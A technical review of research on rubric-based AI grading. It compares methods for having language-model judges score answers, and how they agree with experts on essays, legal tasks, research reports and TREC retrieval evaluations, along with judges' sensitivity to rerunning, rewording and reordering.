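A second experiment by Pan and colleagues does not depend on the disputed labels. Three judges scored the same answers from a small Qwen model. When the judges checked all the rules in one call and gave no reasons, the share of rules passed ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they checked the rules in separate calls and gave reasons, the share ranged from 62% to 74%, so the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges fell from 25 points to 12. This is good evidence that the more careful procedure makes judges' scores more alike, though the experiment does not separate the effect of separate calls from the effect of giving reasons.

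The choice of judge still matters more than the number of calls. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 83.0% and GPT-4o had 56.0%, and neither had helped create the labels. A developer with an old or weak judge would probably gain more by replacing it than by splitting its calls.

### Five ways to reach an overall score

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, tested methods for a different job, which was to predict the score that experts had given a whole answer. They compared five:

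- **Single rubric.** The model receives the task, the answer and the experts' full rubric in one prompt and returns a score.
- **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, detailed decision rules and worked examples.
- **List of items.** The judge checks each required item in a separate call, gives it 0 or 1, and the program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition.** A model turns a descriptive rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program chooses their weights.
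- **Prompt optimisation.** A program called DSPy searches for the wording and examples that give the lowest error on a set of practice answers.

The last two methods used synthetic practice answers. GPT-4.1 wrote answers intended to deserve particular scores, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked that they did.

The four test datasets are 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had scored the essays from 1 to 6 and the logs from 0 to 6. Three people had each voted on whether the AI system complied with each harmful request, which gives a score from 0 to 3. Experts had graded the biology answers against lists of 1 to 22 required items.

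Dev and colleagues measured how far each automated score was from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. An error of 10% on the essay scale is half a point. The table shows the average of their results for five judge models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full and mini versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The "split" column shows results for criteria decomposition on the first two datasets and for the list of items on the other two.

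| Dataset | Single rubric | Split | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| Harmful requests | 11.9% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| DNA-ordering logs | 5.8% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four datasets. On essays, its advantage over decomposition was small for GPT-4.1 (13.4% against 13.6%) but larger for Claude 3.5 Haiku (13.6% against 18.0%). On harmful requests, decomposition roughly doubled or more than doubled every judge's error.

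The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects the choice of model and does not measure this advantage. It compares the single rubric with baseline graders that used the same kind of prompt but weaker models. These were GPT-4.1 nano for the DNA logs and Prometheus, an open model built specifically for grading, for the harmful requests. The fair comparison between methods is along the rows of the table, where the judge models are the same.

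Some of the large errors look like failures of a particular prompt. On harmful requests, four of the five judges had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% after metaprompting. Results this similar suggest that the rewritten rubric pushed different models towards the same score, whatever the answer. Four judges also had identical errors of 18.8% on the DNA logs after prompt optimisation. On harmful requests, optimisation failed badly only with GPT-4.1, which had an error of 46.9%, while the others had errors of 11.6% to 15.3%. These methods are risky without a test on real answers, but the experiment doesn't show that every rewritten or optimised prompt would do badly.

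Decomposition had a similar problem with its practice data. The program chose weights using 85 synthetic essays. GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 9.0% on these essays and 14.2% on real ones, using the structure of two criteria and three sub-criteria from Dev and colleagues' main test. Weights based on real expert scores might have done better.

The biology answers are the exception to the single rubric's advantage, and their grading was the closest of the four to cell-by-cell grading. The experts had awarded a point for each required item, and the list-of-items method did the same. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and also helped the two smaller OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with everything in one prompt. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, but Haiku's improvement is too large to dismiss easily. Dev and colleagues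 suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and none is a reasoning model. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (October 2026) gives another reason not to generalise from one set of prompts. It used 146 assignments from three British universities and three AI models. Each model marked every assignment with no rubric, a condensed rubric or the full rubric, and was told to give a mark directly, assess each criterion first, or choose a degree class and then a mark within it. These options, combined with a third feature of the prompt, made 27 versions. How closely AI marks matched human marks depended on the model, the prompt and the university, so the best method for one course may not be the best for another.

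### Giving the judge a rubric, a reference or both

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Dev and colleagues used long research reports. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, from June 2026, partly fills this gap with six sets of expert-labelled texts that average about 9,250 tokens. Eight judge configurations graded the texts with no aids, with a rubric, with a reference such as an expert report or a correct answer, and with both rubric and reference. The judges used the rubric to grade each text as a whole, so the experiment tests whether written criteria help, but not whether separate verdicts do.

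For most datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs of texts that the judge put in the same order as the experts. A tie counts as wrong unless the experts also had a tie, so accuracy can fall below 50%. For the mathematical and scientific solutions, it is the share of final answers that the judge correctly marked right or wrong. The table averages the eight judges:

| Texts | No aids | Rubric | Reference | Both |
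|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports from DeepResearch Bench | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports in a new, more realistic set | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Scientific surveys: structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Scientific surveys: content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Solutions with one correct answer | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

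Rubrics helped on both sets of research reports, but by very different amounts. Judges did much worse on the new set, which contains 640 Chinese and English documents with their original tables and layout. Even with a rubric, they matched the experts' ordering less than half the time. Results on plain-text reports may therefore overstate how well judges grade the formatted documents that people receive.

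Rubrics made judges worse at comparing the content of scientific surveys and the insight in medical reviews. The rubrics may have drawn attention to features that are easy to describe and away from those the experts valued. The effect also varied between judges. With a rubric, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the structure of surveys rose from 42% to 72%, but its accuracy on their content fell from 33% to 20%.

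References helped most clearly when they contained the correct answer, raising grading accuracy on the solutions from 55% to 82%. A rubric alone made no difference. A research rubric can help in the same way as a reference if each rule states the expected content.

Combining the two aids was slightly worse on average than using a reference alone. Adding material to a prompt can therefore reduce accuracy, as metaprompting did in Dev and colleagues' tests.

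A more specific grading rule could have helped in one case, where a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general points about simulation software, with only a few sentences on the uncertainty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 overall, compared with a human score of 5.87. A rule that required a method for choosing the field's direction would have made the judge check whether the answer gave one.

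### Turning written criteria into code

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) removed the AI judge from the grading step. A language model translates each written criterion into a Python function once, and these functions then score every answer without further model calls, which makes grading much faster. The criteria were general qualities chosen for each dataset, such as accuracy, coherence or emotional appeal, rather than required points for each question.

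The test was whether a method gave the better of two answers a higher score, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. HealthBench supplied medical answers by doctors, paired with answers that a model had written from rubrics for other questions. ArgQuality contains arguments, and HelpSteer contains responses from AI assistants.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
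| GPT-5.5 with no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Written criteria, judged by Qwen3-30B | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Code written by GPT-5.5 | 53% | 81% | 64% |
| Code written by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48% | 82% | 75% |
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 76% | 65% |
| Six versions using text-analysis tools | 42–52% | 67–91% | 58–74% |

On HealthBench, the best code picked the better answer in 53% of 255 pairs. The margin of error is about six points, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing. Claude's version, at 40%, was reliably worse than chance, which means its checks tended to reward features of the poorer answers.

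The code did much better on arguments, where the best version scored 91%. But this test has only 94 pairs, and the nine results ranged from 67% to 91%. A developer could not have known in advance which version to choose. Making the code more elaborate by adding text-analysis tools improved some programs and harmed others.

The generated programs help explain why the results vary so much. GPT-5.5's program for arguments lists terms that often accompany reasoning or evidence, such as "because", "therefore", "study" and "according to". It also lists insults and absolute terms such as "always". These cues may distinguish a developed argument from a careless one, but they cannot establish whether a cited study exists or supports the conclusion. A writer who knew the lists could also easily add the right words.

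Unlike the table checks described earlier, which compare facts such as dates with an answer key, a program that counts evidence words tests only a sign of quality. Translating a vague criterion into Python makes the grade repeatable and open to inspection, but the code still lacks information about what a correct answer contains.

Dhole and colleagues found that the best code beat the written criteria on all three datasets. However, the judge for those criteria was a fairly small model that could answer only yes or no. On ArgQuality, changing the form of its verdict closed much of the gap:

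| Judge | Yes or no for each criterion | Score from 1 to 10 for each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 71% |

When it scored from 1 to 10, the smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-14B, matched GPT-5.5 and came within a point of the best program. Part of the improvement over yes-or-no verdicts came from fewer ties, which count as errors in this test. The model gave equal totals to 17 of the 94 pairs with yes-or-no verdicts and to only one with numerical scores. Counting each tie as half right would raise its yes-or-no result from 65% to 74%, so ties account for about a third of the improvement.

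Yes-or-no verdicts poorly suit criteria that are matters of degree, such as emotional appeal. The experiment therefore shows that code can beat a weak form of rubric grading, but not that it would beat a good criterion judge with specific rules.

### Why the results appear to conflict

*RUBRICEVAL*, by Pan and colleagues, tested whether the judge gave the right verdict on each rule, while the RAND tests by Dev and colleagues checked whether it matched an expert's score for the whole answer. A method can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, because mistakes on individual rules may cancel out in the total.

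Suppose an answer meets 12 of 20 equally weighted rules. Judge A wrongly passes three rules and wrongly fails three others, so it is right on 14 rules and its total is still 12. Judge B wrongly fails three rules and makes no other errors, so it is right on 17 rules but its total is 9. Judge A gives the more accurate total, but Judge B is better for finding faults in the answer, so which judge an experiment favours depends on whether it compares totals or verdicts on individual rules.

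An expert's overall score also may not be a sum of the scores for each part. In the rubric for school essays, a score of 3 describes an essay with one or more weaknesses, such as limited organisation or an accumulation of grammatical errors. An expert could therefore give a 3 to an essay that deserved 5 for argument, organisation and vocabulary but 3 for grammar, even though the equally weighted average is 4.5. A model given the original rubric can apply this condition, but scoring each criterion separately loses it unless the scoring formula includes an exception.

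The two experiments also split the work in different ways. Pan and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only how many went into each call. Dev and colleagues' criteria decomposition created new criteria and weights, so its poor results are not evidence against using separate calls. Their list-of-items method is closer to what Pan and colleagues tested. It had mixed results, with most of the benefit going to smaller models, which fits reasonably well with the gain of four or five points on Pan and colleagues' hard items.

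The content of the written criteria seems to matter more than how finely they divide the answer. The clearest improvements came when the judge received specific information, such as the uncertainties in Jeong's checklists or the correct answers in the long-form benchmark. General criteria gave less consistent results, whether a judge or a program applied them.

Putting the full rubric in one prompt is therefore the sensible starting point for a developer who needs only an overall score like an expert's. Separate verdicts with reasons are probably worth using to find which facts are missing or wrong, especially for long rubrics and weaker judges. The developer should test either method against the same kind of expert grades, whether overall scores or verdicts on individual rules, because a judge may match experts' overall scores and still get individual rules wrong.

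## Whether rubric scores rank answers as experts do

A grader can grade 90% of cells correctly and still rank two answers in the wrong order. The order depends only on the cells where the answers differ, and good answers to the same question often differ on very few cells.

### How accurate verdicts can give the wrong order

Suppose answer A meets 18 of 20 equally weighted rules, answer B meets 17, and a judge has an independent 90% chance of grading each cell correctly. The judge ranks A first 57% of the time, ties them 19% of the time and ranks B first 24% of the time. If B met only eight rules, the same judge would almost never get the order wrong. Rankings are therefore least reliable near the top, where developers usually most want to know which answer is better.

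If a rubric weights its rules equally, a perfect judge would still give the same score to two answers that each meet 18 rules, even if one misses a minor formatting point and the other misses the main conclusion. Short rubrics produce more ties, since two equally weighted yes-or-no rules allow only three totals.

Weights can separate such answers, but bad weights can also rank them in the wrong order. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric gives equal weight to the correct capital, the heading and the closing, the wrong answer scores 2/3 and the right one 1/3. Doubling the weight of the capital only produces a tie.

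The same paper tests a way to choose weights without changing the rules or the verdicts. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of rules twice, in opposite orders, and picks the one that matters more for the question. A preference counts only if the model picks the same rule both times. The more important rule should then have a fixed multiple of the other's weight. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios) finds the weights that best fit the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model makes them again.

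These weights raised the share of answer pairs ranked in the order people preferred from 77.1% to 79.5% on RubricBench, a general test of rubric grading, and from 58.3% to 61.2% on ResearchQA. The largest gain across the six tests, from 72.0% to 76.2%, was on a test of following precise instructions. When GPT-4.1 assigned the weights directly, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every test. The gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the method's settings separately for each test.

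On ResearchQA, a simpler method that only reduces the weight of overlapping rules reached 61.0% accuracy, so most of the gain there probably came from removing double counting. Even the best weights reached only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the weights can't help if the rules don't cover what makes one answer better than the other.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, studied this question with practising lawyers. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to draft questions for a first interview with a client who is being sued, and another is to prepare a checklist for a share offering. Lawyers had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other lawyers had reviewed it. The rubrics award points for required content and deduct them for faults such as invented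 facts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each answer at each of three levels. It was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, nuance and willingness to take a position. These instructions set the intended order, so it didn't depend on either of the grading methods being tested.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each possible pair. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

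| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Lawyers applied the rubrics, so an AI judge's errors can't explain the poor rubric result. The problem must be in the rubrics, in how the lawyers used them, or in the intended order of the answers.

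With the pairwise method, individual lawyers chose the intended answer only two-thirds of the time. The correlation of 0.908 is much higher because it combines about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people judge independently and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, their majority is right about 93% of the time. For a developer who can afford only one expert opinion per pair, the relevant comparison is 67% with 54%.

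Averaging the rubric scores didn't help in the same way. The lawyers' average scores ranked the good answer above the intermediate one on 60% of tasks, the excellent answer above the good one on 53%, and the excellent answer above the intermediate one on 57%. With 30 tasks, none of these figures is clearly better than guessing.

Yang and colleagues also compared scores on individual criteria. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons, fewer in 10.5% and the same in 75.4%. Total scores varied widely, so this wasn't because all the answers were close to full marks. Deductions don't explain it either, since removing them made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

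One likely cause is that the rubrics covered the six qualities unevenly. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched at least one of them, but most of these concerned completeness. An answer could take a clearer position or handle an ambiguity better without earning another point. However, the excellent answers were also supposed to be more complete, so rubric scores should have reflected that difference. Inconsistent grading may have hidden some of it, since the reliability of the scores was only 0.442 when more than one lawyer graded the same answer with the rubric.

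### What the AI graders did

Yang and colleagues repeated both methods with eight AI models, and all eight recovered the intended order better with pairwise choices than with rubric scores. The table shows the share of individual comparisons that matched the intended order for five of the models, counting ties in rubric scores as half right.

| Grader | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
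| Lawyers | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.6% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 89.0% |

Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor rubric result. Its average award for required content rose with the answers' intended quality, from 9.4 points for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. But its average deduction also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the average totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%.

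The rubrics deduct points for each instance of a fault, and the excellent answers were longer, so they had more room for faults. GPT-5.4 may have been right about many of those faults. Even so, a rubric that caps the credit for good content but not the penalty for errors can score a short, cautious answer above a longer, more useful one.

Answer length also complicates the pairwise results. In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the longer answer had the higher intended quality, so a program that always picked the longer answer would have beaten every grader in the table. Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% could reflect good legal judgment, a preference for long answers or both.

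To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker answer in a pair to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 revised pairs. They had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the revised ones. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answers would win 57.0% of comparisons between answers of equal length. On that assumption, about two-thirds of their original advantage over chance was associated with length.

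The longer rewrites may have contained better analysis, so some of this effect may not be bias. But the experiment makes the gap between the two methods much harder to interpret. The 57.0% is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the comparison isn't fair because nobody repeated the rubric grading with the lengths reversed.

### The case for keeping the rubric

Nagl, whose own research includes rubric judges, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics when the task is to order answers by quality. But Nagl's October 2026 review raises two objections to the experiment. First, the quality levels were created by prompting, which moved all six qualities up or down together. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Second, nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers to see whether better work scored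 higher.

Yang and colleagues partly address the first objection by testing answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. On 1,500 pairs of these answers, GPT-5.4 matched the intended order 58% of the time when it compared the two directly and 45% when it used rubrics, so rubrics still did worse. But no lawyers judged these answers, and GPT-5.4 was one of the weaker graders in the main test.

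The second objection seems stronger. The experiment shows that these 30 rubrics, as graders applied them, were bad at separating these answers. A developer could find this problem early by scoring a few pairs of answers where experts clearly prefer one, then revising the rubric if it doesn't separate them.

Nagl also points to a study of 205 student answers from four final exams at US law schools. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with a condensed version of the professor's rubric. Having the model compare answers in pairs with the rubric was no better than having it score each answer separately. This suggests that the rubric's content mattered more than whether the judge saw one answer or two. The test favours rubrics, though, because the professors who wrote them also gave the grades that the model had to match.

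The student answers probably also differed more from one another than three answers by the same model would. A list of issues easily separates a student who spots four legal issues from one who spots two, but it is less useful for separating two competent answers that cover the same issues with different degrees of insight.

A pairwise choice also doesn't show a developer whether either answer is good enough to use, because one wins even if both are bad. Nagl therefore considers pairwise comparison better suited to leaderboards than to exams, which need a grade that doesn't depend on the other candidates and reasons that a student can contest.

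### Ranking systems over many questions

Ranking systems is easier than ranking answers to one question, because many of the judge's random errors cancel out across questions. The judge described earlier puts an answer meeting 18 rules ahead of one meeting 17 only 57% of the time. But if one system has that one-rule advantage on each of 100 questions, the judge will almost always rank that system first overall.

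*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge model agreed with experts more closely on the ranking of AI systems than on individual criteria. The benchmark has 649 Chinese legal questions and 12,337 yes-or-no criteria written by legal experts. Three experts and the judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the same rubrics to grade six systems' answers to 50 of the questions. The model agreed with an expert on 79.4% of individual criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. It put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as an expert did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.80.

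Different judge models agreed even more closely. When three other models graded all 18 systems in the benchmark, each ordered 151 or 152 of the 153 pairs of systems as Qwen did. But most pairs were easy to order, because the systems' scores ranged from 5.7% to 75.2%. The differences among the top three, which scored 75.2%, 75.1% and 74.4%, were not statistically significant. The first two differed by 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −1.06 to 1.25.

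A ranking that is stable across judges can still change with the mix of questions. On the 117 questions where no system scored 75% or more, GPT-5.2 rose from 14th place to eighth, and the top two systems swapped places.

The way Chen, Li and colleagues refined the rubrics also helped produce a clear ranking. They had tested the rubrics on answers by three Qwen models of different sizes, and looked for faults in a rubric if a smaller model outscored a larger one or the scores were too close. They then dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. This is a sensible way to find weak rubrics, but it partly builds the expected order into the benchmark.

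The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides evidence from research-style questions. In one track, systems search a fixed document collection and write a cited answer of up to 400 words. Graders compare each answer with a list of required facts, which TREC calls nuggets. The main score is the share of essential facts that the answer fully supports.

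*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2025 results. Models drafted the facts for 22 questions, and human assessors edited them. The assessors and GPT-4.1 each graded the same 20 systems against those facts. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about 0.84, calculated from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimal places.

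The rankings were similar even though GPT-4.1 was much more lenient. It gave every system a higher score than the assessors did, averaging 34% compared with their 25%. The increase ranged from 3 to 16 percentage points across systems, which changed some of the closer rankings, including the top two. Those systems scored 39% and 37% with the assessors but 48% and 50% with the model.

The model also graded systems that the assessors hadn't, and in this larger group 12 systems scored between 47% and 50%. When models wrote the facts without human editing, one of the systems that had scored 47% came first, with 55%. A developer should treat systems with such close scores as roughly equal unless testing on more questions shows a difference.

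Upadhyay and colleagues found that the main score agreed best with fully manual grading when models only checked the facts, and least when models also selected the relevant documents and wrote the facts. For this score, who chooses the required facts seems to matter more than who checks them. The pattern was less clear for a broader score measuring how many parts of the question an answer covered.

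In the previous year's results, automatic and mostly manual grading agreed less on individual questions than on whole systems. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports a strong correlation for whole systems but an average Kendall's tau of only 0.518 within questions. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), a later analysis of the 2024 track, gives averages between 0.360 and 0.539 for different versions of the grading. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods agree on the order of about 68% to 77% of pairs of answers to the same question.

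TREC and LexRubric therefore show that models can apply a list of requirements well enough to rank systems whose average scores are not too close, but not that experts who read the answers without the list would prefer the same systems. Nagl cites one smaller test that addresses expert preference more directly, from Nagl's earlier work on German court press releases. A judge using five general criteria ranked ten systems much as experts had, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

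Using more questions doesn't remove a fault in most of the rubrics. If the three quality levels in JudgmentBench are treated as three systems, GPT-5.4's average totals over the 30 tasks rank the excellent one last, because its answers lost the most points in deductions.

Some developers need to rank answers to the same question, for example to choose the best of several drafts for a user or to train a model on its better answers. They can't rely on errors cancelling out across questions. They could reasonably use the rubric to reject drafts with serious faults, then have a judge compare the remaining drafts in pairs with the rubric in view. Alternatively, Nagl suggests awarding up to a tenth of the points for overall qualities, such as how well an answer weighs the issues, with a written reason for each award. Nagl says such hybrids still need testing.

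## Tests that repeat, reword or try to fool the grader

A grader's verdict should stay the same if nothing relevant has changed. Researchers test this by grading an answer again, rewording a rule without altering its meaning, or changing something about the answer that the rule doesn't cover. If two yes-or-no verdicts on the same point differ, at least one is wrong. These tests can therefore find errors without human labels, but not errors that the grader makes every time.

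### Grading the same answer again

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested whether GPT-5 gives the same verdicts when it repeatedly grades software patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. An AI agent studied each program and wrote a rubric of yes-or-no rules, and GPT-5 judged the patch by those rules. For the repeat test, GPT-5 applied 100 rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, five times each. The five verdicts were not all the same for 2% of Sonnet's rules and 9% of Qwen's.

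Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more stable rules. This is plausible, but the samples are small. If the two models' rules were equally stable, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time.

Small rates of instability add up over a rubric, which matters most for all-or-nothing scores. If 2% of rules are unstable, independently of each other, a 20-rule rubric has a 33% chance of containing at least one. At 9%, the chance is 85%.

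The three-run test by Wang and colleagues is the closest evidence for research answers. Its two Gemini judges were inconsistent on only about 1% of rules, though they would probably have been inconsistent on a few more over five runs.

A code check gets a perfect score on any test that repeats the grading, but so does a program that passes every answer, because repetition measures only random error and code has none. A table grader can still give different results if it uses a model to match names before the code runs.

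### Rewording the rules

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how much the wording of a written policy affects a judge's decision about whether an AI agent's logged actions were safe under that policy. A model reworded the policy in three ways: restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people checked that each new version kept the policy's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and strictness.

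Judges also change some verdicts when they get the same prompt twice. Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens with three reruns, then subtracted that rate from the rate at which verdicts changed after rewording. A negative figure means rewording changed fewer verdicts than a rerun did.

| Judge | Changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes: sentence structure | Extra changes: synonyms | Extra changes: exceptions moved |
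|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

The subtraction matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after rewording. Nearly all of those changes were ordinary variation between runs. About a fifth of Gemini's replies to reworded policies were unreadable, and the table leaves them out.

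Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to changes that don't matter as to changes that do. This seems too strong, since replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. The conclusion fits small changes in meaning better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changed fewer of DeepSeek's verdicts than a rerun did, while moving the exceptions, which should have made no difference, changed an extra 9.1%.

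They also rate GPT-5.6 Sol as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases under policies with the same meaning. But that share includes verdicts that would have changed on a rerun anyway. Rewording caused no extra changes overall, so randomness could explain the changes on clear-cut cases.

A changed verdict can be an improvement. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a judge called its behaviour unsafe on every rerun. Moving an irrelevant exception changed the verdict to safe, which seems right.

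These policies are longer than most research rules, and a one-sentence rule with no exceptions has less to rearrange. Conditional rules like those in *GDP.xlsx* are closer to what Weng and colleagues tested. A developer who uses them should settle on one wording before comparing systems, because rewording moved 2.9% to 7.4% of the graded logs across the pass mark, though it left their order mostly intact, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94.

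Wording can also make a judge stricter or more lenient overall. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, to the policy, most of the verdicts that changed went from safe to unsafe.

Using several judges may help more here than with shared misconceptions. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the logs where at least one did. A vote among different models should therefore cancel many of the errors that depend on wording, though Weng and colleagues didn't test this.

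### Changing the order and the labels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed how a scale from 1 to 5 appeared in the prompt. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed 16% to 28% of its scores, depending on the change and the dataset, and the small model Qwen3-8B changed 28% to 46%. Without a baseline from rerunning the original prompt, it isn't clear how many of these scores would have changed anyway.

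The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On one dataset, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the usual layout and between 0.56 and 0.60 with the others. Its scores changed by only 0.16 to 0.34 points on average, so most changes were probably between neighbouring scores that were both defensible.

Judges may also favour some numbers regardless of what they mean on the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) cites a correction by Asato and colleagues that estimates this tendency by asking the model for random numbers.

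*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a score's position in the list from the effect of the score itself. Each judge graded every text ten times, with the five score descriptions rotated so that each appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the opposite bias, while the larger gpt-oss-120b was close to even.

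Reducing the scale to two options didn't remove the position bias. On average, the six judges chose their favoured position between 52% and 59% of the time, and for most of them the bias was stronger than on a five-point scale. This may be because the two options described very different levels of quality, so neither fitted a middling text well. Position should matter less for a factual rule, such as whether a report gives a particular tuition figure.

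Using the rotated scores instead of the standard-order scores changed which of four candidate answers came first on 15% to 41% of prompts. This probably overstates the harm, because whole-number scores often tie and averaging over ten orders breaks those ties. Some of the new winners may have been tied with the old ones in the standard order.

The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one call, the average score for a criterion typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its best and worst positions in the list, and by as much as 0.8. Xu and colleagues found that shuffling the criteria works about as well as an exact rotation. For the judges that benefited from averaging scores over several orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

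Grading each rule in its own call removes any effect of rule order. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared separate calls with a single call for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. On yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed instructions, separate calls raised agreement with human experts (Kendall's tau) from 0.17 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama. When the models answered all the questions in one call, they said yes too often.

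The human verdicts came from an existing dataset, so this comparison avoids the bias towards separate calls in Pan and colleagues' labels, but it doesn't settle whether separate calls are better. On 13 comparisons of individual qualities in school essays, separate calls were significantly better on 11 and worse on none for Llama, but better on six and worse on four for GPT-4o.

### Changes that should affect the verdict

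Some prompt edits change many scores because they give the judge information it needs. When Li, Dou and colleagues added a reference answer worth full marks, about 46% of GPT-4o's scores changed, far more than after any change of order or label. When they used the reference and took a majority vote over three runs, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.55 to 0.63 on another.

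Huynh and colleagues similarly added context and three scored examples to the essay rubrics, and had the models score each quality in a separate call. GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.51, so an edit that helps one judge may make another worse.

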